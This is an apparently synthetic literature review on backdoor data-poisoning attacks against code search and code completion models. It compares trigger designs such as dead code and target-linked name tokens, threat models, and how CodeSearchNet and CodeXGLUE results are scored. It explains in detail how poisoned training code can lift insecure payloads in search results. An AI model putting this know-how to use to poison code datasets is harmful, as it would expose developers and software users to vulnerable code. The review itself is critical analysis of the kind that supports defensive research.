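# Trigger design in poisoning attacks on code search and code completion models

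## How code models are poisoned and what a trigger is

Neural networks now do code search and code completion for programmers. A code search model takes a request in plain English, such as "read a table from a text file", and returns functions that fit it. A code completion model takes the code typed so far and proposes what comes next. Both learn from very large collections of source code, most of it from public repositories on sites such as GitHub, where anyone can publish. A contributor can therefore teach a model something its builders never intended. In *data poisoning*, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model misbehaves, without touching the training itself. The usual aim is a *backdoor*, which is behaviour that the model learns from the poisoned examples and shows only when a particular pattern in the code, the *trigger*, is present. The model performs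 normally on everything else, so ordinary tests do not reveal the backdoor.

The idea of a trigger comes from image classification. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a street-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed limit signs when they carried a special sticker. In 2020, *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* by Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi and *You Autocomplete Me* by Schuster, Song and colleagues applied it to code models. In *A Survey of Trojans in Neural Models of Source Code*, Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2023) call the trigger the main design point of such an attack, because its form affects how easily people and detection software notice it.

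### How the models work

A code search model has to compare English queries with code. It commonly does this with two encoders, one for English and one for code, as Husain, Wu and colleagues (2019) describe in *CodeSearchNet Challenge*. Each encoder is a network that turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers, 128 of them in their baseline models), and both place their vectors in the same space so they can be compared. The training data are functions from open-source projects, each with the comment its programmer wrote to document it. The comment stands in for a search query because nobody has millions of real queries matched to the right answers.

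Training pulls the two halves of each pair together. If uᵢ is the vector of function i and vᵢ the vector of its description, the quantity to minimise over N pairs is

loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(uᵢ·vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ·vᵢ) ]

The product uᵢ·vᵢ is large when the two vectors point the same way, and the sum over j also includes the other functions as distractors. The loss therefore falls when a description lies closer to its own function than to the rest. To answer a query, the system computes the query's vector and returns the functions whose vectors are nearest to it. The system does not check whether those functions are correct or safe. The code encoder can also use any feature that helps match functions with descriptions, even one unrelated to what the code does, and poisoning relies on this. During preprocessing, the system splits names into parts, so "camelCase" enters the encoder as "camel"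 and "case", which will matter for triggers.

A completion model takes a single sequence of tokens (words, symbols or fragments of them) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The editor builds its suggestions from the likely ones. Schuster and colleagues studied two such models. Pythia, which Microsoft deployed in its Visual Studio editor, uses the program's syntax tree and ignores comments. The other, built on OpenAI's GPT-2, uses the raw text, including comments. Neither model has access to the code after the cursor.

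Many newer completion systems use the code after the cursor as well as the code before it. *Green AI* (2026) calls this "fill-in-the-middle" and distinguishes it from left-to-right prediction. The two are trained in nearly the same way. *Structure-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining for Code* (2025) explains that developers split a document into a beginning, a middle and an end, move the middle to the last position, mark the joins, and then train on next-token prediction as before. In a left-to-right model, only code before the cursor can act as a trigger, whereas a fill-in-the-middle model could in principle respond to a pattern on either side.

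### What the attacker controls

Most studies of code search assume a weak attacker. *Backdooring Neural Code Search* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2023) assumes one who can access only a small part of the training data, cannot control the training procedure, and does not need to know the model's architecture or settings. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) makes the same assumption and describes the attack in three stages. First, the attacker plants examples in public sources. The developers then collect the data, perhaps filter out suspicious items, and train the model. Finally, they deploy the model, perhaps with another filter on its inputs. The attacker's examples have to survive any filtering, but the attacker doesn't know what filtering the developers use.

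A *training-controlled attack* gives the attacker much more control. Schuster and colleagues, who call it model poisoning, let the attacker fine-tune the completion model directly on chosen files. In *BadNets*, the attacker is a dishonest contractor who trains the network and can change the learning rate or even set the parameters by hand. Success under those conditions shows that a model can hold a backdoor, but it is much weaker evidence that someone who only contributes files to a repository could plant one, so the two kinds of result should be considered separately.

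Adversarial examples differ from backdoors, which are faults an attacker puts in the model beforehand, although both often involve the same edits to code. In an adversarial attack, the model was trained without tampering, and the attacker looks for a change to the input that makes it fail. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019), for instance, describes a search that changes a variable's name while the model's learned parameters stay fixed. Gu and colleagues compare such failures to bugs in a non-malicious model.

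Who supplies the trigger once a poisoned model is in use depends on the task. In code search, the attacker does, by placing code that contains the trigger in the collection developers search. In code completion, the developer types the input. Schuster and colleagues point out that their attacker cannot modify this input, so the trigger cannot be an arbitrary pattern and must be something developers write on their own. This difference is much of the reason researchers test such different triggers for the two tasks.

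### From training to query

In *You See What I Want You to See*, the first study of backdoors in code search, Wan and colleagues (2022) describe an attacker who chooses whom to target, which trigger to use, and what to make developers adopt. In code search, the attacker chooses whom to target by picking a *target word*. When a query contains that word, the poisoned model should rank code containing the trigger high. Wan and colleagues chose "file" and "data", which occur often in queries and so expose many developers. In code completion, the attacker may target everyone who writes a certain kind of code, or only the files of one project or programmer. Wan and colleagues use "targeted" for attacks on chosen words, while Schuster and colleagues use it for attacks on chosen victims. The code that the attacker wants developers to adopt is the *payload*, which is insecure but looks plausible where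 it appears. Both groups call it the "bait", and Hussain and colleagues use "payload" more broadly for any output the attacker wants.

Suppose the target word is "calendar" and the trigger is a marker M, which can be any pattern that doesn't change a program's behaviour. The attacker inserts M into functions whose descriptions mention calendars. In the training data, M then appears only beside descriptions that contain "calendar". Because M helps distinguish the right function from the distractors, the code encoder learns to place functions containing M closer to such descriptions. *BadCS* (2023) describes a variant in which the attacker also adds the target word to the descriptions.

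Later, the searchable collection contains a function with both M and the payload, such as a date parser that omits a necessary check. A developer searches for "convert a calendar date to text". The parser does roughly what the query asks, but several sound functions do it better and would normally rank higher. M makes up for this difference and moves the parser up the results. A search for "sort a list of numbers" still returns the usual results.

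The payload played no part in the training. Sun and colleagues stress that the trigger is harmless code and that the vulnerable function needs no description, because the model only has to connect the target word with the trigger. Someone inspecting the training set for insecure code might find none. It is harder to keep the payload out of the training data for code completion, because the model has to write the payload itself. Schuster and colleagues therefore put the insecure choice in their poisoned files, directly after the trigger.

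### The formal definition

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi defined a backdoor as a pair of operations, and Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, still use their definition. The trigger operation T turns an input x into a slightly different input T(x). The target operation r turns the correct output y into the output the attacker wants, r(y). For a model f and ordinary pairs (x, y), the attacker wants the probability

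Pr[ f(T(x)) = r(y) ]

to be high, while the model's performance on unaltered inputs stays close to that of an unpoisoned model. The second condition is necessary: a malware detector that labelled every program "safe" would meet the first one without needing a trigger at all. The poisoned examples are pairs (T(x), r(y)), which the attacker mixes with clean pairs (x, y).

The operation r may return the same output every time, such as the label "safe", which Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi call a static target. A dynamic target depends on y. Their example is a model that describes code in words and, when the trigger is present, puts a false assurance about safety before an otherwise correct description. T may be random, so that applying it twice to the same program can give different results. T may also leave x unchanged. Hussain and colleagues note that when x already contains the chosen pattern,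 the attacker needs only r.

Code search fits this scheme less well. *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (2024) treats the query with the target word as the input and the function with the trigger as the output, so the trigger is no longer in the input. Success also depends on ranking rather than on one exact answer. Let d(q, c) be the distance between query q and function c, let b be a less relevant function that the attacker wants to promote, and let T(b) be b with the trigger inserted. A clean model gives d(q, c) < d(q, b). In the formulation of *You See What I Want You to See*, the attack succeeds if d(q, c) > d(q, T(b)). Researchers therefore measure how far the code with the trigger rises in the ranking, using the average normalized rank (ANR) or the attack success rate (ASR), and check ordinary search quality with the mean reciprocal rank (MRR).

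### Why code limits the choice of trigger

Triggers are harder to add to code than to images. Changing a few pixels leaves an image intact, and the change may be too small to see, but a reader can see every edit to code, and one misplaced character can stop a program from compiling. Lee and colleagues list three requirements for a program that carries a trigger: it must still compile, it must behave as before, and the trigger pattern must be rare in ordinary code.

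Code containing a trigger must still compile, which rules out the simplest method from work on natural language, inserting an odd word into a text at random. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models*, applied that method to 500 programs and none of the results were valid code, while all 2,000 programs with triggers designed for code were valid. They checked validity with a parser, which detects syntax errors but would miss others, such as a variable of the wrong type.

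Researchers disagree about whether a poisoned program must behave as it did before. Lee and colleagues require this, arguing that tests and reviewers would otherwise catch the altered program, and they cite Li and colleagues in support. But Li and colleagues explicitly let the program's function change, because nobody runs training files, and Schuster and colleagues also allow this. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because the requirement depends on how the code is used. A file used only as training data can be broken without anyone noticing, but a developer will reject a broken function that a search engine offers.

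When the attacker supplies the trigger, choosing a rare pattern keeps ordinary users from activating the backdoor by accident. If the pattern were common, users would notice the backdoor's effects and somebody would investigate. In code completion, however, the attacker relies on developers to write the trigger themselves, so a pattern they hardly ever write would hardly ever do harm.

### Five kinds of trigger

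A *fixed trigger* is a piece of dead code that the attacker inserts unchanged into every poisoned example. Dead code is code that never runs or has no effect on the program's result. A typical example of a fixed trigger is a print statement behind a condition that is never true.

To make a *grammatical trigger*, the attacker generates the dead code at random from a small grammar, a set of rules with a probability for each option. One example may receive a loop and another a conditional, with different numbers and messages inside. The insertions share a general shape, but no line has to appear in all of them.

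A *name trigger* changes the name of a function or variable but leaves the statements alone. The attacker either adds a token to the name, as Sun and colleagues do, or replaces the whole name, as Li and colleagues do in one of their methods. Search models split names into parts, so an added token can reach the encoder as a separate unit. Sun and colleagues choose a different token for each target word, whereas Wan and colleagues use the same dead code for every word.

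With a *context trigger*, the attacker inserts nothing into the victim's code, so T does nothing. The trigger is code that developers write anyway, such as a call to an encryption library at the point where they must choose a setting. A model trained on the poisoned files learns to follow that code with the payload.

An *adaptive trigger* is different for every program, because the attacker computes it from the program itself. Yang and colleagues first train a small model, the crafting model, on clean data. For each program, they then search for new variable names that push the crafting model towards the output they want, and use those names as the trigger. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) gives the example of renaming the variable "path" to "data" when the attacker wants an output related to data. Li and colleagues instead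 have a language model write a trigger snippet that suits the surrounding code.

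## The CodeSearchNet benchmark and the measures of attack success

How well a trigger appears to work depends partly on the test data and how the attack is scored. Wan and colleagues (*You See What I Want You to See*), Sun and colleagues, and *BadCS* all tested their code search attacks on CodeSearchNet, a collection that researchers at GitHub and Microsoft released in 2019. But they prepared the data differently and started their attacks from different positions in the search results, so their scores are hard to compare.

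### The corpus and its human-judged queries

Husain and colleagues collected public GitHub projects that at least one other project uses, leaving out forks and projects whose licence forbids redistribution. They cut the code into functions and paired each documented function with its comment. To make the comments look more like search queries, they kept only the first paragraph of each and dropped comments of fewer than three tokens. They also removed functions of fewer than three lines, test functions, constructors and near-duplicates. The corpus covers Go, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Ruby and contains 6,452,446 functions. Of these, 2,326,976 have a comment, including 503,502 in Python.

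CodeSearchNet also has a much smaller set of real queries. Husain and colleagues combined common Bing searches that had often led people to code with rewritten questions from an existing dataset, then removed those that were only technical names, which left 99. They used their own search systems to retrieve ten functions per query and language. Volunteer programmers gave 4,026 ratings of how well the functions fitted the queries, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (exact match), about half of them for Python. Agreement between raters was moderate. Some raters marked down correct functions for poor quality, including bad security practices, so they might also have marked down a function that contained a payload.

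None of the three attack studies used these 99 queries. Instead, they tested on held-out comment–function pairs, with the comments as queries. Sun and colleagues say in a footnote that they use "comment" and "query" interchangeably. A practical reason for using comments is that they supply many more queries containing a given target word. About 6% of the Python comments contain the word "file", so a test set of some 23,000 pairs supplies about 1,400 queries with that word, whereas 99 queries would supply about six at the same frequency. The drawback is that target words chosen from comments can be unlike search terms. The 20 most frequent words that Sun and colleagues found include "return", "given", "param" and "specified", which are typical of documentation, and few people would type "param" into a search box.

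The papers also give different sizes for what looks like the same data. Wan and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both cite the full 2,326,976 pairs and put the Python part at 457,461. That is 46,041 fewer than Husain and colleagues counted, and neither paper explains the difference. The released files may contain fewer pairs than the published table. Both groups trained on 90% of the Python pairs, or about 412,000, although Husain and colleagues had suggested that everyone keep the original split of 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing.

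*BadCS* reports 251,820 Python examples. This figure counts only the training examples left after a stricter selection in *GraphCodeBERT* (2020), which introduced a model pretrained on code. That selection leaves out functions that a parser cannot read and comments that are empty, are not in English, or contain items such as web addresses. With its 13,914 validation and 14,918 test queries, the filtered Python set has 280,652 pairs, about 61% of the original 457,461.

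### Scoring a search attack

The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) measures search quality on ordinary queries. If Q is the set of test queries and rank(q, c) is the place at which the model puts the right function c for query q, then

MRR = (1/|Q|) Σ 1/rank(q, c)

A model that ranks the correct function 1st, 2nd and 10th for three queries has a mean reciprocal rank of (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or 0.53. Poisoning attacks usually change this score very little.

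MRR is useful for comparing a model before and after poisoning, but much less so for comparing papers. It depends on how many other functions are ranked alongside the correct one (999 in Husain and colleagues' tests) and on how the researchers cleaned the data and trained the model. For CodeBERT, a model pretrained on code and English, the Python score without poisoning is 0.93 in Wan and colleagues' study, 0.92 in Sun and colleagues' and 0.84 in *BadCS*. The scores differ far more for the BiRNN, an older recurrent network, with 0.19 in Wan and colleagues' study and 0.59 in *BadCS*. Wan and colleagues' attack worked best against this network, which was poor at search even before it was poisoned.

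The success of the attack itself needs other measures. Let c′ be the function with the trigger and |C| the length of the ranked list. The average normalized rank and the attack success rate are

ANR = (1/|Q|) Σ rank(q, c′)/|C| × 100%

ASR@k = (1/|Q|) Σ 1[rank(q, c′) ≤ k]

where Q now contains only queries with the target word, and the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the list has 1,000 functions and, for three queries, the function with the trigger ends up at places 4, 120 and 210. The normalized ranks are 0.4%, 12% and 21%, so the ANR is 11.1%. Only one of the three is in the top five, so the ASR@5 is one in three.

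If the places are instead 100, 110 and 124, the ANR is still 11.1%, but the ASR@5 is zero. The top five places make up only 0.5% of a list of 1,000. An ANR of 11.1% corresponds to an average place of 111, which is on the twelfth page if a search engine shows ten results at a time, where hardly any developer would look. Sun and colleagues' attack showed a similar gap. With a single token as the trigger, its ANR averaged 11.13% and its ASR@5 averaged 1.58%. In their abstract, they describe the vulnerable code as ranking "in the top 11%", which is accurate but easy to misread.

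List length matters too. Fifth place is 0.5% of the way down a list of 1,000 but only 0.02% of the way down a list of 23,000, about the size of the whole Python test set. Wan and colleagues and Sun and colleagues define ANR with a symbol for the length and don't report the number, so readers cannot turn their percentages into places. The length in *BadCS* can be worked out roughly. Its best results combine an ASR@5 of 100% with an ANR of 0.10%, which fits first place in a list of 1,000. (*BadCS* prints the condition for ASR@k as "less than k", which would make ASR@5 a count of the top four. This is probably a slip.)

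ANR also needs a baseline, because inserting a trigger changes a function's text and therefore its vector, even in a model with no backdoor. Wan and colleagues took functions from the middle of the list, added the trigger and ranked them with unpoisoned models. The ANR was 50.4% for the BiRNN, 48.9% for a small Transformer and 43.8% for CodeBERT. An attack on CodeBERT that reached 42% would therefore have achieved almost nothing. Wan and colleagues also computed the ANR for queries without the target word, to check that the trigger doesn't raise the code's rank for those queries too.

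### Where the code starts

Wan and colleagues took functions from the middle of the list, which makes the test hard. A function halfway down usually has little to do with the query, so the trigger has to make up the whole difference. The test is also unrealistic, because a developer who asked for a date converter would not use an image filter even if it ranked first. A real attacker would start with a function that nearly fits the query. *BadCS* starts from rank 500, which is also the middle if its lists do contain 1,000 functions.

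Sun and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, in which they inserted the trigger into the function ranked 11th, because they argued that users typically see only the top ten results. With their name trigger, the function reached the top ten for 78.75% of queries and the top five for 40.06%. With the dead-code trigger they used for comparison, it reached the top five for 20.75%, about half as often, although it had almost never done so from the middle of the list. Testing only from the middle would therefore make dead code appear completely ineffective.

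The results from place 11 are still hard to interpret. A function there needs to rise only one place to enter the top ten, and any edit to its text might do that by chance. Sun and colleagues give no figure for an unpoisoned model in this test, so some of the 78.75% may not be due to the backdoor. The ASR@5 is more convincing because it requires a rise of at least six places.

### Two denominators for the poisoning rate

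Wan and colleagues define the poisoning rate as a share of the examples whose query contains the target word. At a rate of 100%, every training example with "file" in its comment supplies a poisoned example. These make up about 6.2% of the whole training set according to their results table, though they give 6.3% and 6.6% elsewhere in the paper. A rate of 25% is about 1.6% of the whole set. The same rate poisons more of the training set when the target word is more common. A rate of 100% is 5.1% of the set for "data" but 11.9% for "return", one of Sun and colleagues' target words. *BadCS* instead gives its rate, usually 10%, as a share of the whole set.

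| Study | Python training pairs | Starting place of the code | Poisoned share of the whole training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | about 412,000 | middle of the list | 1.3–6.2% |
| Sun and colleagues | about 412,000 | middle of the list; also place 11 | 1.3–11.9% |
| *BadCS* | 251,820 | place 500 | usually 10%; also 1–15% |

Even two rates with the same type of denominator can be misleading to compare, because the training sets differ in size. About 25,000 functions make up 10% of the *BadCS* set but only 6.2% of the larger one. That is a lot of code for a single contributor to place in public repositories.

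It also matters whether the poisoned examples replace clean ones or are added to them. Lee and colleagues replace clean examples, so the training set stays the same size. The three search studies define the poisoned training set as the original data plus the poisoned examples. Read literally, this keeps every clean original, so at a rate of 100% only half of the functions described with "file" carry the trigger. But Wan and colleagues also say that at 100%, all the training examples with that word receive the trigger. An attacker who only contributes files could not do that, because most of those functions belong to other people.

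### Success rates when the model gives a label

ANR has no meaning for a model that outputs a label or a piece of text. For such tasks Lee and colleagues use CodeXGLUE, a collection of 14 datasets for ten tasks that Lu, Huang and colleagues (2021) assembled in *CodeXGLUE*. Three of the datasets matter here:

- Defect detection uses Devign, 27,318 C functions from two open-source projects with manual labels. The model must decide whether a function is vulnerable.
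- Clone detection uses BigCloneBench, pairs of Java functions, and the model must decide whether the two do the same thing. The CodeXGLUE version builds about 1.7 million pairs from only 9,134 code fragments, so each fragment appears in roughly 380 pairs.
- Code repair uses Bugs2Fix, which pairs faulty Java code with its correction.

In defect detection the attacker typically wants the model to pass vulnerable code as safe. Researchers take M vulnerable functions from the test set, insert the trigger and count how often the model f returns the target label y*:

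ASR = (1/M) Σ 1[f(T(xᵢ)) = y*]

An unpoisoned model also labels many vulnerable functions safe. Lee and colleagues trained CodeBERT on clean data, and its accuracy on defect detection was only 63.1%. When they gave this model vulnerable functions with triggers, it labelled between 51% and 63% of them safe, depending on the trigger. An attack with an ASR of 60% on this task may therefore have planted no backdoor.

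Lee and colleagues' results include such a case. They poisoned 0.1% of the training set, chose the examples at random, and used a trigger that rewrites a number as an equivalent expression. The unpoisoned model had an ASR of 58.1%, so the poisoned model's 53.8% does not show that the attack worked half the time. With a fixed piece of dead code as the trigger, the ASR was 60.6% against 56.7% for the unpoisoned model, a gain of 3.9 points. The unpoisoned model had caught about 43% of the vulnerable functions, and the backdoor suppressed roughly a tenth of those detections.

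The baseline has to be measured separately for each trigger. The unpoisoned model's baseline was 50.8% when Lee and colleagues inserted an assertion that is always true, and 63.4% when they renamed the function. If both triggers reached an ASR of 70% after poisoning, their raw success rates would be equal, but the gain over the baseline would be about 19 points for the assertion and less than 7 for the new name.

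The problem is much smaller in clone detection, where the clean model returned the target label for only about 8% of the pairs with a trigger. It almost disappears in code repair, because the attack succeeds only if the model writes one exact piece of faulty code, which a clean model is very unlikely to do. An ASR of 90% is therefore a gain of about 82 points in clone detection but only 27 to 39 in defect detection.

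### Limits of the benchmarks

CodeSearchNet's most serious weakness for this purpose is that it uses comments as queries. Husain and colleagues acknowledge that programmers often write a comment at the same time as the function and so tend to use the same words in both, which someone else searching for the code would not. Some comments are also out of date. Their own tests showed the effect on the models. A model with self-attention scored best on the comment–function pairs (an average MRR of 0.70, against 0.62 for a simple model that ignores word order), but the simple model did best on the 99 real queries.

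When Lu and colleagues replaced function and variable names with neutral placeholders, CodeBERT's MRR on Python fell from 0.869 to 0.507. Name triggers therefore act on the part of the code that these models use most. The effect of real queries on the attack results is less clear. If queries shared fewer words with the code, the right function would match less strongly and might be easier to displace, but developers might also use the target word less often.

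Duplicates are probably less of a problem, since Husain and colleagues removed near-copies when they built the corpus, though they don't report how many their filter missed. In the attack studies, researchers poisoned the corpus after it had been cleaned, so the poisoned functions never had to pass its checks on popularity, licence and duplication. The experiments therefore measure the effect of poisoned code once it is in the training set, but not how much of it would get there.

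The corpus's functions also date from 2019 or earlier, so later models may have been trained on them. *BadCS* notes that CodeBERT was trained on CodeSearchNet. The model may therefore have already processed clean copies of the same functions when researchers fine-tune it on a poisoned version. Wan and colleagues credit pretraining on a large body of code for CodeBERT's resistance to their attack, but this overlap could be part of the reason.

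CodeXGLUE includes two later test sets for Python search that address some of these faults. WebQueryTest uses real search queries, but its task is only to judge whether a given function answers a given query, so an attack on it would need a different measure from ANR. AdvTest keeps the ranking task, with all 19,210 functions in the test set as candidates for each query, and replaces function and variable names with placeholders. Those placeholders would erase a name trigger but leave most inserted dead code in place, so the published version of AdvTest would not allow a fair comparison of the two triggers. Poisoning research still relies on the older collections in 2026. Lee and colleagues, for example, took all three of their tasks from CodeXGLUE and did not test code search.

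## Experiments on code search: inserted code against changed names

Most of the evidence on which triggers work in code search comes from two papers. In *You See What I Want You to See*, Wan and colleagues inserted dead code into functions. A year later, Sun and colleagues instead added a token to a name and reported a much stronger attack, BADCODE. It beat their rerun of the dead-code attack on both models and all three target words they tried. But the advantage is smaller than it appears from the headline figures. For one of the two target words that both papers used, it disappears when BADCODE is compared with Wan and colleagues' original published result.

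### Dead code in three models

Wan and colleagues attacked three search models. They trained two small networks from scratch: a BiRNN, which processes a function token by token in both directions, and a three-layer Transformer. They only fine-tuned the third model, CodeBERT, for search. Their fixed trigger was a few lines at the start of a function that import Python's logging library, followed by a loop that would log a test message but runs zero times.

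In the main experiment, they added these lines to the roughly 25,000 training functions whose descriptions contained "file". The test functions started in the middle of the list of search results.

| Model | ANR before poisoning | ANR after | ASR@5 after | ANR after, queries without "file" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN | 50.37% | 4.43% | 72.96% | 82.68% |
| Transformer | 48.86% | 7.91% | 5.21% | 67.46% |
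| CodeBERT | 43.81% | 29.07% | 0% | 53.00% |

The BiRNN and the Transformer have similar ANRs, but a developer would see very different search results. With the BiRNN, nearly three quarters of the functions reached the top five, and the rest must have ranked about 16% of the way down the list on average, given the ANR of 4.43%. With the Transformer, the functions rose almost as far but usually missed the first page. On CodeBERT, the trigger raised functions about 15 points more than it did on the clean model, and none reached the top five.

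For queries without "file", the trigger lowered the code's rank in the search results. This happens because functions with the trigger serve as distractors during training for descriptions that don't mention files, so the encoder moves them away from those descriptions. In effect, the trigger becomes a label for the topic "file". This also helps hide the attack, because a function with the trigger rarely appears in unrelated searches.

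The BiRNN's MRR dropped by about a seventh, from 0.191 to 0.164, but Wan and colleagues do not regard the drop as significant. They are probably right, because the MRR stayed at 0.191 when they poisoned the same share of the data with a grammatical trigger. The drop looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of poisoning.

Wan and colleagues attribute CodeBERT's resistance to its pretraining. But they trained the two small networks for 40 passes over the data and CodeBERT for four, so the small networks processed each poisoned example ten times as often. The number of passes is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Sun and colleagues later fine-tuned CodeT5, another model pretrained on code, for a single pass, and the same kind of dead code worked slightly better on it than on CodeBERT.

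### Why varying the dead code changed little

Wan and colleagues also tested a grammatical trigger, which randomizes the loop's range, the type of log message and five letters of the message. On the small networks it performed about as well as the fixed trigger. For "file", the ANR was 4.5% on the BiRNN and 8.2% on the Transformer, compared with 4.4% and 7.9% for the fixed trigger. For "data", the ANRs of the two triggers differed by at most 0.2 percentage points on both networks.

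The grammar can produce about six billion different insertions, but they differ very little. Every one loads the same library, contains a loop that never runs, and logs a message with the same opening words. A model can learn these constant parts and ignore the rest. The experiment therefore shows that small changes to dead code don't weaken a backdoor in these networks, but it doesn't show what would happen if the insertions had less in common.

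On pretrained models, the fixed trigger was usually better. When Wan and colleagues poisoned all the available examples, CodeBERT's ANR with "file" was 29.1% for the fixed trigger and 38.0% for the grammatical one. With "data", it was 13.8% for the fixed trigger and 21.0% for the grammatical one. Sun and colleagues made six more comparisons at the same poisoning rate, and the fixed trigger did better in all of them. Its lead across the eight comparisons ranged from 1.4 to 8.9 points.

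The order was less stable when Wan and colleagues poisoned fewer examples. When they poisoned three quarters of the "file" examples, the grammatical trigger reached an ANR of 24.2% on CodeBERT, while the fixed one was weaker at 44.2%. When they poisoned all of them, the grammatical trigger's ANR rose to 38.0%. Poisoning more examples should not weaken an attack by 14 points, so single results on CodeBERT probably have an error of about that size. Neither paper reports repeated runs.

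### A token tied to the target word

Sun and colleagues argued that a model learns a single name more easily than several lines of code, and learns faster still if the trigger is already related to the target word. BADCODE therefore uses a different token for each target word.

A suitable token is common in functions whose descriptions contain the target word and uncommon in functions described with other words. The first condition helps because ordinary training examples then already link the token to the target word, and the poisoned examples only strengthen the link. Many frequent tokens fail the second. Four of the ten most frequent tokens for "file", including "get" and "name", are also among the ten most frequent for "data", so they are too widespread to distinguish functions about files. Sun and colleagues therefore removed the shared tokens. The fifteen tokens they then tested were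 all fragments of two or three letters.

To check this reasoning, they poisoned CodeBERT with four tokens of each kind and measured the ANR. They also recorded the model's attention to the token, which is the weight it assigns to that token when processing the function.

| Kind of token | Target word | Average ANR | Range of ANR | Average attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | "file" | 44.87% | 35.40–61.67% | 0.0046 |
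| common but shared | "file" | 49.39% | 43.27–51.93% | 0.0056 |
| common but shared | "data" | 43.75% | 39.88–47.58% | 0.0071 |
| target-specific | "file" | 21.27% | 15.22–26.98% | 0.0133 |

The difference is large, and even the weakest target-specific token did better than every token of the other kinds. The comparison also leaves out the token that later proved strongest for "file", with an ANR of 10.42%, so it does not overstate the difference.

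The average for random tokens combines two different results. Two of the four tokens were ordinary strings, "attack" and "id", and their ANRs were 61.67% and 46.87%, so neither produced a backdoor. The other two were nonsense strings that programmers would rarely write, and both reached about 35.5%. This suggests that common tokens give no backdoor and that rarity alone gives only a weak one. The strong results came from tokens that were both distinctive and already associated with the target word. The evidence for rare tokens comes from only two strings, but their results agree closely.

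In BADCODE, Sun and colleagues both moved the trigger from inserted code to a name and tied it to the target word. The nonsense strings also help to separate the effects of these two changes. If names were generally better places for a trigger, the nonsense strings should have beaten dead code. But in Sun and colleagues' rerun, fixed dead code reached 34.20% for the same word and model, about the same as the nonsense strings. Most of BADCODE's advantage therefore seems to come from the link with the target word. Testing dead code chosen to suit the target word would settle the question, but neither paper did this.

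The attention values are weaker support than Sun and colleagues suggest, because a model can evidently attend to a token without moving the function towards the target word. Sun and colleagues take the low values for random and shared tokens as evidence that the model had failed to learn the association. The pattern holds on average, but the shared token "error" received an attention of 0.0152 for the word "data", as much as the better target-specific tokens, and its ANR was still 40.51%. Among the four target-specific tokens, the one with the highest attention was only third best.

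One might also suspect that a token associated with "file" would lift a function in any model, poisoned or not. That was not a large effect. On clean CodeBERT, functions with the five "file" tokens had an average ANR of 46.91%, only slightly better than the middle of the list. (The paper describes this column as ranks before the trigger was added, but the values differ from token to token on the same model, so they must include the token.)

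### Name tokens against dead code

In their main comparison, Sun and colleagues trained CodeBERT and CodeT5 on data poisoned for "file", "data" or "return". They used four triggers: the fixed dead code, the grammatical dead code, one target-specific token, and a mix that randomly assigned one of five target-specific tokens to each poisoned function. All figures are ANRs.

| Target word and model | Fixed dead code | Grammatical dead code | One name token | Mix of five tokens |
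|---|---|---|---|---|
| "file", CodeBERT | 34.20% | 40.86% | 10.42% | 17.40% |
| "file", CodeT5 | 23.49% | 26.80% | 10.17% | 22.32% |
| "data", CodeBERT | 27.71% | 32.21% | 16.38% | 27.54% |
| "data", CodeT5 | 31.02% | 33.60% | 8.28% | 26.67% |
| "return", CodeBERT | 26.13% | 27.54% | 13.16% | 23.29% |
| "return", CodeT5 | 23.77% | 27.53% | 8.38% | 22.19% |
| Average | 27.72% | 31.42% | 11.13% | 23.24% |

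The single token performed best in every test, and its smallest lead over fixed dead code was more than 11 points. Sun and colleagues say their attack outperforms the earlier one by 60%, which is the relative fall in average ANR from 27.72% to 11.13%. None of the triggers harmed ordinary search much. The average MRR was 0.928 without poisoning, 0.924 with fixed dead code, 0.923 with the single token and 0.918 with the mix.

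Mixing the tokens removed most of the advantage. The mix was 4.5 points better than fixed dead code on average, but one result, "file" on CodeBERT, accounts for most of that, and the lead averages only 2 points across the other five rows. Each token in the mix appears in about a fifth as many poisoned examples, so the model has fewer chances to learn each one. Sun and colleagues proposed the mix because they found it harder to notice, so an attacker who chose it would get better concealment but a weaker backdoor.

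The BADCODE paper gives no separate results for function names and variable names. A function's name usually describes what the function does, so it may affect a search model's results more than the name of a rarely used variable. Since BADCODE changes one or the other at random, its average could combine a strong effect for one with a weak effect for the other.

### How much of the advantage remains

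For CodeBERT, Sun and colleagues tried five tokens for each word and used the best one in their main comparison. The three tokens in that comparison have an average ANR of 13.32%, while all fifteen, reported in an appendix, average 17.94%. Fixed dead code averages 29.35% on the same model, which is 16 points worse than the best tokens and about 11 points worse than the average for all fifteen.

Sun and colleagues defend the selection by noting that an attacker could try several tokens on a small dataset and keep the best. That is reasonable if the tokens rank the same way on the victim's model, but they did not test this. They also ran only one fixed version of dead code, so they could not pick the best of several as they did with tokens. And when results vary from run to run, the best of five will look better than it is.

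The selection also affects the baseline. The clean ANR they list for each word on CodeBERT is the average over all five tokens, while the poisoned ANR is for only one of them. For "file", the best token had a clean ANR of 41.77%, compared with the 46.91% in the main comparison, so poisoning improved its position by about 31 points rather than 36.

The basic finding still holds, because even the weakest of the five tokens for each word beat the rerun of fixed dead code. The closest case was "return", where the weakest token had an ANR of 21.62% and dead code had 26.13%. All fifteen comparisons came out the same way, which is unlikely to be chance. However, the five tokens for each word were compared with the same dead-code run, so one bad run would affect five results.

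The practical gain is less clear. The single token's ASR@5 averaged 1.58% over six tests, but most of that came from "return" on CodeT5, at 5.80%. The other five tests averaged 0.73%. Over all fifteen tokens on CodeBERT, the average was 0.39%. The best choice of token also depends on whether the attacker wants the best average rank or the most appearances in the top five. For "return", the token with the best ANR reached the top five for 0.88% of queries, while another with a slightly worse ANR did so for 1.96%.

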